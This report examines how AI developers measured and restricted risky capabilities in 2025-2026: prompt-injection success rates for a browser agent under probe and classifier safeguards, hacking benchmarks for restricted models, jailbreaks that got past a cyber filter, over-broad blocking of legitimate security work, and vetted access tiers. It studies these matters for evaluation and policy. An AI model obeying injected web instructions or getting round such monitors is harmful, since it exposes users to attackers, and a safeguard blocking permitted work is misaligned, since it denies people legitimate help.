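With the pilot's safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 would have lowered the rate from 10.7% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%, and doing both lowered it to 1.4%. Most of the reduction in 2025 therefore came from the safeguards. With 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per figure, the differences between models in the last column are too small to rank them with much confidence.

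In 2026 the results became less consistent. The July system card gives results for attacks that professional red teamers developed in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. The models reasoned before acting ("extended thinking") and ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, which now also runs the side panel.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, strongest safeguards |
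|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

A more capable model is evidently not always harder to fool. Sonnet 5 resisted nearly all the attacks without safeguards. Almost a third succeeded against Mythos 5, a successor to the model whose release Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, so it depended on the safeguards.

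The strongest safeguards have two layers. Probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, check what a web page or email contains before Claude acts on it. A classifier then checks what Claude is about to do. Anthropic described the layers as failing independently, meaning that attacks that get past one are no more likely than others to get past the second. If that is true and each layer misses one attack in ten, the two together would miss one in 100. However, a request that looks ordinary could get past both.

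Better safeguards helped even without a new model. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with the safeguards in use at the time. By July, the rate for the same model had fallen to 0.08%, a difference of only about five attempts.

After the Opus 5 results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* correctly noted that the rate of zero applied only with the safeguards on. But Anthropic runs at least the probes in every Cowork session, so the 3.7% rate without safeguards does not describe what users face either. The general-release announcement gives no figure for how many harmless actions the classifier stops, though OpenAI published one for Operator's injection monitor. A classifier that blocks too much could lead users to switch it off or approve everything.

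### How much a zero can show

For the general release, Anthropic reran its initial evaluation and found that no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. It then retired the test because the results could no longer show improvement.

A result of zero successes in 123 independent attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.4%. At that rate, the chance that all 123 attacks would fail is 0.976^123, or about 5%. Statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the "rule of three".

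The 123 cases came from 29 scenarios, however, so they were not independent. If all versions of a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be equivalent to closer to 29 independent cases than 123, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

It is also unclear whether the newest models scored zero on those same 123 cases. Anthropic wrote that it first developed the test when it released the pilot, but the note under its results refers to the test from November 2025. If the zero came from the November test, which involved thousands of attempts, the limit would be much lower, at roughly 0.14% for 2,200 independent attempts. But those attempts also came in groups, with up to 100 in one environment, so they may not be independent.

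The pilot's browser-specific test is weaker evidence. Anthropic did not give the number of cases in its announcement, and a rate of 35.7% could come from as few as 14 cases, with five successes. With only 14 cases, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 19%.

Results from Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions, show that repeated attacks on a model are far from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that very strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some targets were probably very hard to break and others easy. An average over all attempts hides this, so Anthropic's later system cards also count the scenarios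 in which at least one attempt succeeded. For Opus 5 without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios, or 8.5%.

### Old tests and new attackers

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a test once a developer builds defences against it. Anthropic adds each new attack that works to a library and uses the library to train later models and safeguards, so a good score on familiar attacks may mean only that the defences work against those attacks. Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security".

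Anthropic's own figures include two cases in which safeguards for Claude in Chrome were less effective against later attacks. The pilot's safeguards halved the attack success rate on 123 test cases, but against an automated attacker in November 2025 they lowered it by only about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and a twentieth for Opus 4.5. Anthropic then improved the safeguards, which cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. But when it later tested Opus 4.5 against red teamers' stronger attacks, the strongest safeguards from November 2025 reduced the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

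The 1.4% and 16.7% results are both for Opus 4.5, with safeguards of about the same date. Some of the difference may come from the test set-up, because Anthropic ran the later test with extended thinking and graded it differently, but most of it probably comes from the attackers. The 11.2%, 1.4% and 0.08% results each involved a different attacker, so together they don't show steady progress. With the 2026 attacks, the 1.4% would be about twelve times higher.

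Red teamers developed the 2026 attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on other models, so the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to those models. This reuse might also help explain why Opus 4.8, which is closely related to 4.7, did worse without safeguards than the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic kept the 129 environments out of training, which makes the test fairer at first, but it can still become outdated.

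Results also vary with what the agent is operating, so the browser figures don't measure Claude's safety in general. VentureBeat reported that no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it controlled a graphical interface.

The published tests also do not cover every attack on the browser extension. They use instructions hidden in web content, but researchers warned in July 2026 that other extensions in the same browser could manipulate Claude's (Udinmwen, 2026, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a similar weakness in several companies' agents.

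A low attack success rate can still produce many victims, because one planted instruction can reach every agent that reads the page. If 100,000 agents read an attack that worked 0.3% of the time, the highest rate at general release, about 300 would follow it. Anthropic said all the successful attacks in that test were in low-severity scenarios.

### Sites and actions that stayed restricted

During the pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from sites for financial services, adult content and pirated material. By November 2026 it still blocked adult sites and known piracy sites, but let Claude open financial sites with the user's permission. Anthropic did not publish an attack rate for financial sites, so the tests give only general support for this change. Its guide still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts.

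The guide also prohibits Claude from:

- trading shares or making other investments
- getting past CAPTCHAs
- entering sensitive data
- collecting images of faces.

The ban on sensitive data is probably not absolute, since the same guide lists entering sensitive information among the actions that need the user's confirmation. Claude must also ask before making a purchase or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. On Enterprise plans, the extension stays off until an administrator turns it on.

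Only some of these limits relate closely to prompt injection. Requiring the user to confirm a purchase can stop an attack that has already fooled the model. The ban on collecting facial images protects other people from the user, so Anthropic couldn't use injection test scores to decide when to lift it. The block on piracy sites may keep Claude away from malicious pages, but a company worried about copyright would block them anyway.

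### The missing pass mark and the pressure from rivals

In August 2025, Anthropic said that before releasing Claude in Chrome more widely, it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and get attack success rates "much closer to zero". It did not set a specific target, and both 2% and 0.1% would fit that description. It also did not say which test it would use or how many attempts an attacker would get.

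A numerical pass mark alone would not have helped much. Opus 4.5 would have met a 2% limit in November 2025 but failed it badly against the attacks of 2026. A useful pass mark also needed to specify the attacker, such as new outside red teamers given ten attempts in each of 100 environments that the defenders had never seen. Anthropic could have set such a condition in August and still improved its tests later.

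Competition was also pushing Anthropic towards release. Anthropic wrote in August that browser agents were "already emerging", which made its safety work urgent. SiliconANGLE listed rival products: Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini for Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot for Edge. OpenAI already offered ChatGPT agent on its cheaper plans and added Atlas in October. Anthropic opened its extension to all Max subscribers about five weeks after Atlas, and to subscribers on its cheaper plans in December. Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users* said Anthropic was "finally" letting more people in.

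Competition can explain Anthropic's hurry better than it can explain the restricted access. A company concerned only with keeping up would probably not have started with 1,000 people when OpenAI already served subscribers on several plans. The price of the Max plan doesn't explain the waiting list either, because everyone waiting had already paid it. Limited computing capacity might explain the list. In October Anthropic made Haiku 4.5 the default for speed, and that model is probably also cheaper to run.

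Competition and demand explain the timing of the September and December expansions at least as well as the tests do, since Anthropic published no new attack rate with either expansion. The November expansion is harder to judge. The new safeguards had produced a large measured improvement, but Anthropic was also launching Opus 4.5 and had a commercial reason to show it off. The tests are a more plausible explanation for the added autonomy in 2026, because Anthropic built and tested a classifier to check each action before it stopped requiring approval for each one.

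## Hacking ability in Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and OpenAI's models, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them, which some users might use in attacks. Anthropic's limits on Claude in Chrome had mainly been meant to protect users from attackers. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public, but had a weaker model answer requests that seemed to involve hacking.

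According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model's hacking ability came from its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer can't switch it off the way OpenAI switched off image input. Removing it would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming, which most customers pay for.

### Restricting one field inside a general model

Anthropic left the hacking ability in Fable 5 and added a filter. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two stages of screening. A probe like those in Claude in Chrome screens every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the model together determine whether to block.

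When the system blocks a request, most of Anthropic's products send it to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the company's next most capable model, and tell the user. Opus 4.8 is also competent at hacking, but anyone could already use it, so an attacker whose request is sent there gains nothing from the release of Fable 5.

The same model without the hacking filter is called Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic offers it only to organizations it has vetted. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, asks for much the same help as a criminal does. Vetting provides information that a classifier lacks about who is asking and with whose permission.

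In July, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to recognize legitimate users |
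| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a "safety margin". Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so a slightly disguised harmful request is still likely to be blocked. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy people whose requests were harmless.

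### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's employees had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead it started Project Glasswing, in which Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations got access.

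Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and restricted the partners' use of the model to cybersecurity. It used probes to monitor for misuse but not to block anything, so that trusted defenders could work without interruption. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other, perhaps less careful, developers had equally capable models. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

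Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview contains several results from before the announcement:

- On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the model solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran, in every one of ten attempts. The test was by then too easy to distinguish strong models.
- On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a short description, it scored 0.83 on the first try, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6.
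- In a test based on the Firefox browser, it far outperformed Opus 4.6 at turning known crashes into working exploits.

Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so the result does not mean that the model could break into an ordinary user's browser. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had since fixed. Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still came out ahead. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

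Anthropic put more weight on the model's results on real software. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, was 27 years old. These discoveries are harder to dismiss than benchmark scores because the people who maintain the software can check them.

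### Outside tests of Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

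Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The exact rate matters less for the restriction than the model's ability to complete the attack at all, since an attacker can try repeatedly.

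The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In June the research organization Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit it, a distinction that most of the publicity had not made.

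To compare exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and measured each model against the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI found that sceptics who thought the two models about equal were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The version that Glasswing partners received was much stronger than the early one. It also completed a second of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, on industrial systems, which the model in the institute's first report had failed to complete.

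The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 well-known organizations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may explain much of this increase, but the partners had also just received a great deal of free computing time to search with. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing time.

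The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. CyberScoop reported similar evidence. In three weeks, customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws with a product based on Opus 4.8, which was publicly available.

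curl is an unusually hard test, since its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and one project can't settle the question. But Epoch AI's distinction helps to explain which part of the restriction the tests support. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and older models were already good at that. An attacker also needs a working exploit, and there the jump was real.

### Did the results lead to the restriction?

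Anthropic had the test results before it decided how to release the model. It wrote in the April system card that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners "based on these findings". OpenAI never linked test results so directly to its decisions on image input or Voice Engine. The AI Security Institute's published evaluation and Epoch AI's review can't have prompted Anthropic's decision, but these outside assessments largely confirmed the ability that worried the company.

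Anthropic had no threshold requiring that a model with these scores stay restricted. It stated in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Instead, people at Anthropic looked at the results and judged them alarming enough. That is a respectable way to make a decision, but it gives outsiders no standard to hold the company to next time.

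Despite the headlines, Anthropic may not have given anything up by holding Mythos back. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Cost may also have played a part, because such an expensive model is probably hard to serve to millions of people. After the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.

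Neither point explains the choice of partners. A company short of chips would more likely have sold the model to whoever paid most, and it would not have given away credits to maintainers of free software. Limited capacity could explain a delay, but the hacking results explain much better who got access.

### Fable 5 and the reopening in June

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the project had begun with about 50 members, who had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to CyberScoop's report on the expansion, Anthropic was still ruling out a public release of models in this class for lack of sufficient safeguards.

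One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone.

This was not quite the reversal it appears to be. In April the company had named wide access as its eventual goal and planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. In the month before the launch it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. But the speed is striking, and it can't be due to any drop in the model's ability. The June system card has results for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its special safeguards:

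| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full exploit completed | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model found a flaw and got at least partway to an exploit | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

The new model was slightly better at hacking than the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April, so if tests justified releasing it, they must have been tests of its safeguards.

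The table also shows that the fallback to Opus 4.8 makes a large difference for exploits, where Opus 4.8 gets about half as far, and very little difference for reproducing known flaws. That fits Epoch AI's finding that the new class of model stood out mainly in exploitation.

When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the safeguard classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%. They took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, out of a maximum of 300, so the model usually did some work on the task before they intervened. In its launch announcement, Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's hacking evaluations. It added that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in those runs.

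Other tests did include attempts to get around the safeguards. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. A bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without anyone finding a "universal" jailbreak that opens up a whole range of harmful behaviour. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

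That last finding is the most informative. Anthropic knew before the launch that skilled testers were making progress, and released the model anyway. It argued that no developer can rule out universal jailbreaks, and that the realistic aim is to make them slow and costly enough for the company to catch before anyone uses them widely. This is a reasonable standard, but Anthropic did not say how slow or costly jailbreaks must be, so readers can't tell what result from the institute would have delayed the launch.

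Anthropic added extra safeguards to Mythos 5 because it found the model's scores high enough to worry about, although the model's formal risk rating did not require them. Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for hacking. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still depends on people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run such an operation entirely by itself and develop new methods as it goes. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1.

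Besides hacking requests, Fable 5's classifiers also sent Opus 4.8 most requests about biology and chemistry, suspected distillation attempts (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers), and some work on building frontier language models. Anthropic gave safety reasons for the last two restrictions, but they also protect its business. The hacking filter has no such obvious commercial benefit, since it makes the product worse for paying customers.

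Capacity clearly shaped one part of the launch. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June and planned to charge extra afterwards, because it did not know whether it could meet demand. It said so publicly and kept this limit separate from the safety measures.

### Wrongful blocking and the replies to it

Anthropic announced that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts justified fallbacks too, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions in which the safeguards wrongly triggered, although people often took it as the error rate.

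An average over all sessions also obscures the effect on the people most affected, because it combines penetration testers, who may run into the classifiers all day, with people who use Fable 5 to write letters and may never notice them. The share of legitimate security requests that the system blocks would be more useful to defenders, but Anthropic did not publish that figure at launch.

Users soon complained about the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found them too broad, and cited this as a sign of the safeguards' strength. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the filter might also divert legitimate security work, and described the approach as deliberately conservative.

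Anthropic mainly replied that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, and that the company would narrow the classifiers after launch. Another argument in Anthropic's favour is that if it had waited for a more accurate filter, everyone would have kept using Opus 4.8 for everything. A security worker who falls back to Opus 4.8 for some requests is no worse off than before, though still at a disadvantage compared with a vetted competitor who has Mythos 5.

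After a dispute with the US government in June, Anthropic added a classifier that it said flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In October, all users could use the public models to look for flaws in their own source code, but the classifiers could still interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works.

The company also had professionals whose work was wrongly blocked apply for vetted access. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) applied in the spring, after Claude blocked their work one morning, and was approved the same afternoon. The researcher did not resent it and compared the process to walking in through the front door. The approval shows that the classifier had been wrong about this researcher, but one quick approval can't show how the programme treats other applicants.

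### Anthropic's vetted access for security work

The Cyber Verification Program began in April with a single level of access. Anthropic described it as free and open to applications, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet models. The stronger Mythos models remained restricted to Glasswing partners, and according to Axios, organizations spent two months lobbying for a place.

Anthropic then began to open up Mythos 5 too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. On 6 October the company merged its arrangements into one programme with three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

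| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | 25 |

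All three tiers include Mythos models. An independent researcher can now apply to use one with a paid plan, a passport and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. In April, only about 50 organizations could use one. But individuals can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit development. Those require a higher tier. The Glasswing partners had fewer limits in April, when the classifiers did not block their requests.

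The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. Organizations seeking Red Team Access must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and show evidence of real security work, such as a recognized accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic also wants assurance that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It aims to decide on applications within two weeks, but by late 2026 high demand was causing delays.

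In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and a few other activities. It normally requires members to let it keep records of what they do, so that it can look for misuse afterwards. Even approved users may have some requests wrongly blocked.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also explains why Anthropic may reject an organization. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It cannot make these judgements by testing the model, because they concern people and institutions. The guide gives no attack or misuse rate for members so far, so the case for widening access in October rests on experience that Anthropic has not shared.

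### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. The programme launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold before it made its decision, but the test results did not prove that the model had crossed it.

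Individuals could qualify by verifying their identity, and companies could ask for access for a whole team. Approved users met fewer refusals and automatic blocks during defensive work. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing without permission.

A second level followed for models built for security work. According to AppSec Santa, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April. OpenAI had earlier mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter. By June, Axios described the two companies' systems as much alike, with OpenAI vetting researchers and organizations for access to models that could speed up their defences.

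OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Test results offer some support for treating the two models differently, since GPT-5.5 completed 34% of the steps in ExploitBench and Mythos Preview completed 69%. Anthropic ran that comparison with safeguards off and the same software for each model. GPT-5.5 might have scored higher with a set-up designed for it.

The clearest case of a rating leading to a restriction came later, when OpenAI limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities after finding that the model might reach Critical, the level above High.

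### What the US government decided

Two restrictions from the summer of 2026 belong in a different account, because the companies did not choose them.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US Commerce Department applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not target.

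| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

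The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic disputed what the report showed. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass exposed nothing attackers couldn't already get elsewhere.

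This is Anthropic's account, and the company wanted its product back on sale. But it named the models, so others who have the report can easily check the claim. The comparison is also the right one to make, because a jailbreak of a powerful model matters to the extent that it gives access to the model's most powerful abilities. A jailbreak that only gets the model to do routine work is a much smaller failure.

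Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they considered both extraordinarily strong. That judgement may have helped to end the controls, but it also makes them harder to justify in hindsight because it covered the old safeguards too.

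The episode led Anthropic and several partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, having just lost its main product for over two weeks, but an agreed scale would at least give governments and developers a threshold to debate before an incident.

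In the second intervention, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis found that the result worked like one.

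OpenAI could in theory have declined, but it had good reason not to after what had happened to Anthropic. The narrow first release of GPT-5.6 is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of its own test results, even if those results supported caution.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and downloadable weights

The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on accounts in the same way, because it planned to let people download its model. People who download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own computers. Moonshot then has no classifier between the user and the model, no record of the requests and no account to close. It also can't withdraw downloaded copies the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within a day.

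A developer in this position has to build the restriction into the model itself. It can train the model to refuse, but users can undo this with further training. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would learn less about them.

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the cut lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept about five-sixths of the gain over its predecessor.

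Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but it shows that this safeguard had little effect. This is probably because hacking skill comes largely from being good at code, as Anthropic said when explaining Mythos Preview's abilities, and Moonshot did not want to remove coding ability. Someone could also try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Until then, it could still have limited who used which abilities. Afterwards, anyone with enough hardware, vetted or not, could run a model that had scored 81%. That score can't be compared with ExploitBench or CyberGym results to judge how close the model comes to Mythos 5, because each test has its own tasks.

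### Cryptography in December 2026

By the end of the year, the concern had spread from flaws in particular programs to cryptography, the mathematics used to protect data. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses their research had found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

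The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Here too a result came before the restriction, this time the discovery of actual weaknesses rather than a benchmark score. Outsiders can't examine the result because publishing the weaknesses would reveal them to attackers. The companies also haven't said how the new safeguards will work or how they will test them.

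Harmful requests will probably be harder for the classifiers to identify than before. In July, Anthropic classed testing cryptographic protocols for research as low-risk dual use and intended to allow many such requests. But a mathematician checking whether a cipher is sound may ask for the same proof as one who wants to break it. An attack on a widely used cipher would also threaten far more people than a flaw in one program.

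The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a filter that also blocks the people designing replacement ciphers would delay defenders who may already be short of time.

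## How access tiers work and when they reduce harm

A developer that considers a model useful but risky can publish it, withhold it, or give some people partial access. Anthropic's three tiers for security workers are an elaborate form of partial access. OpenAI chose a simpler form in February 2019 for GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs.

### From staged release to differential access

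OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and at first released only the smallest. It feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three one at a time over the next nine months, an approach it called staged release.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI studied GPT-2 with four partner research institutions while it withheld the larger versions. OpenAI also monitored online forums where people might plan to misuse the model. It found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse. OpenAI gave this as one reason for releasing the two largest versions, but warned that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. The restriction was also losing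 its effect by then, because students at two universities had replicated GPT-2 and one group had published its version.

Once OpenAI had published a version of GPT-2, it had no control over what people did with it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) therefore classes the release as "selective disclosure" and proposes an alternative. Under structured access, the developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it under conditions. The developer must limit who may use the system and for what, and must also stop users from altering or copying it to escape those limits.

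Shevlane uses DialoGPT to show what goes wrong without such controls. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either couldn't use it at all or found substitute code online and had full use of it.

A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged release options in six levels: fully closed, released in stages, hosted by the developer, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Greater openness lets outsiders study a system more thoroughly but makes misuse harder to control. A feature restriction can put one model on several levels at once. For example, Voice Engine was available through the API with preset voices, while its cloning function was closed to almost everyone.

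In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on "differential access" to AI with hacking abilities. It argues that developers usually ask how attackers could misuse an ability and neglect to ask which defenders could safely use it. For low-risk abilities, it recommends promoting access widely. For medium-risk ones, developers should manage access, and for the most dangerous ones they should deny it by default but still admit a few defenders. The report illustrates managed access with three tiers:

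| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of operating systems, security products and other important software | Use the full model with minimal safeguards, even to automate clearly malicious operations |
| 2 | Smaller security vendors, start-ups, independent researchers | Write a demonstration exploit, but not get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target |
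| 3 | Everyone else | Use the model with safeguards against dual-use requests |

The first tier gets the most freedom partly because its members are better at keeping their accounts secure. These members are also the most attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, so a stolen first-tier account would do the most damage.

### What a developer has to decide

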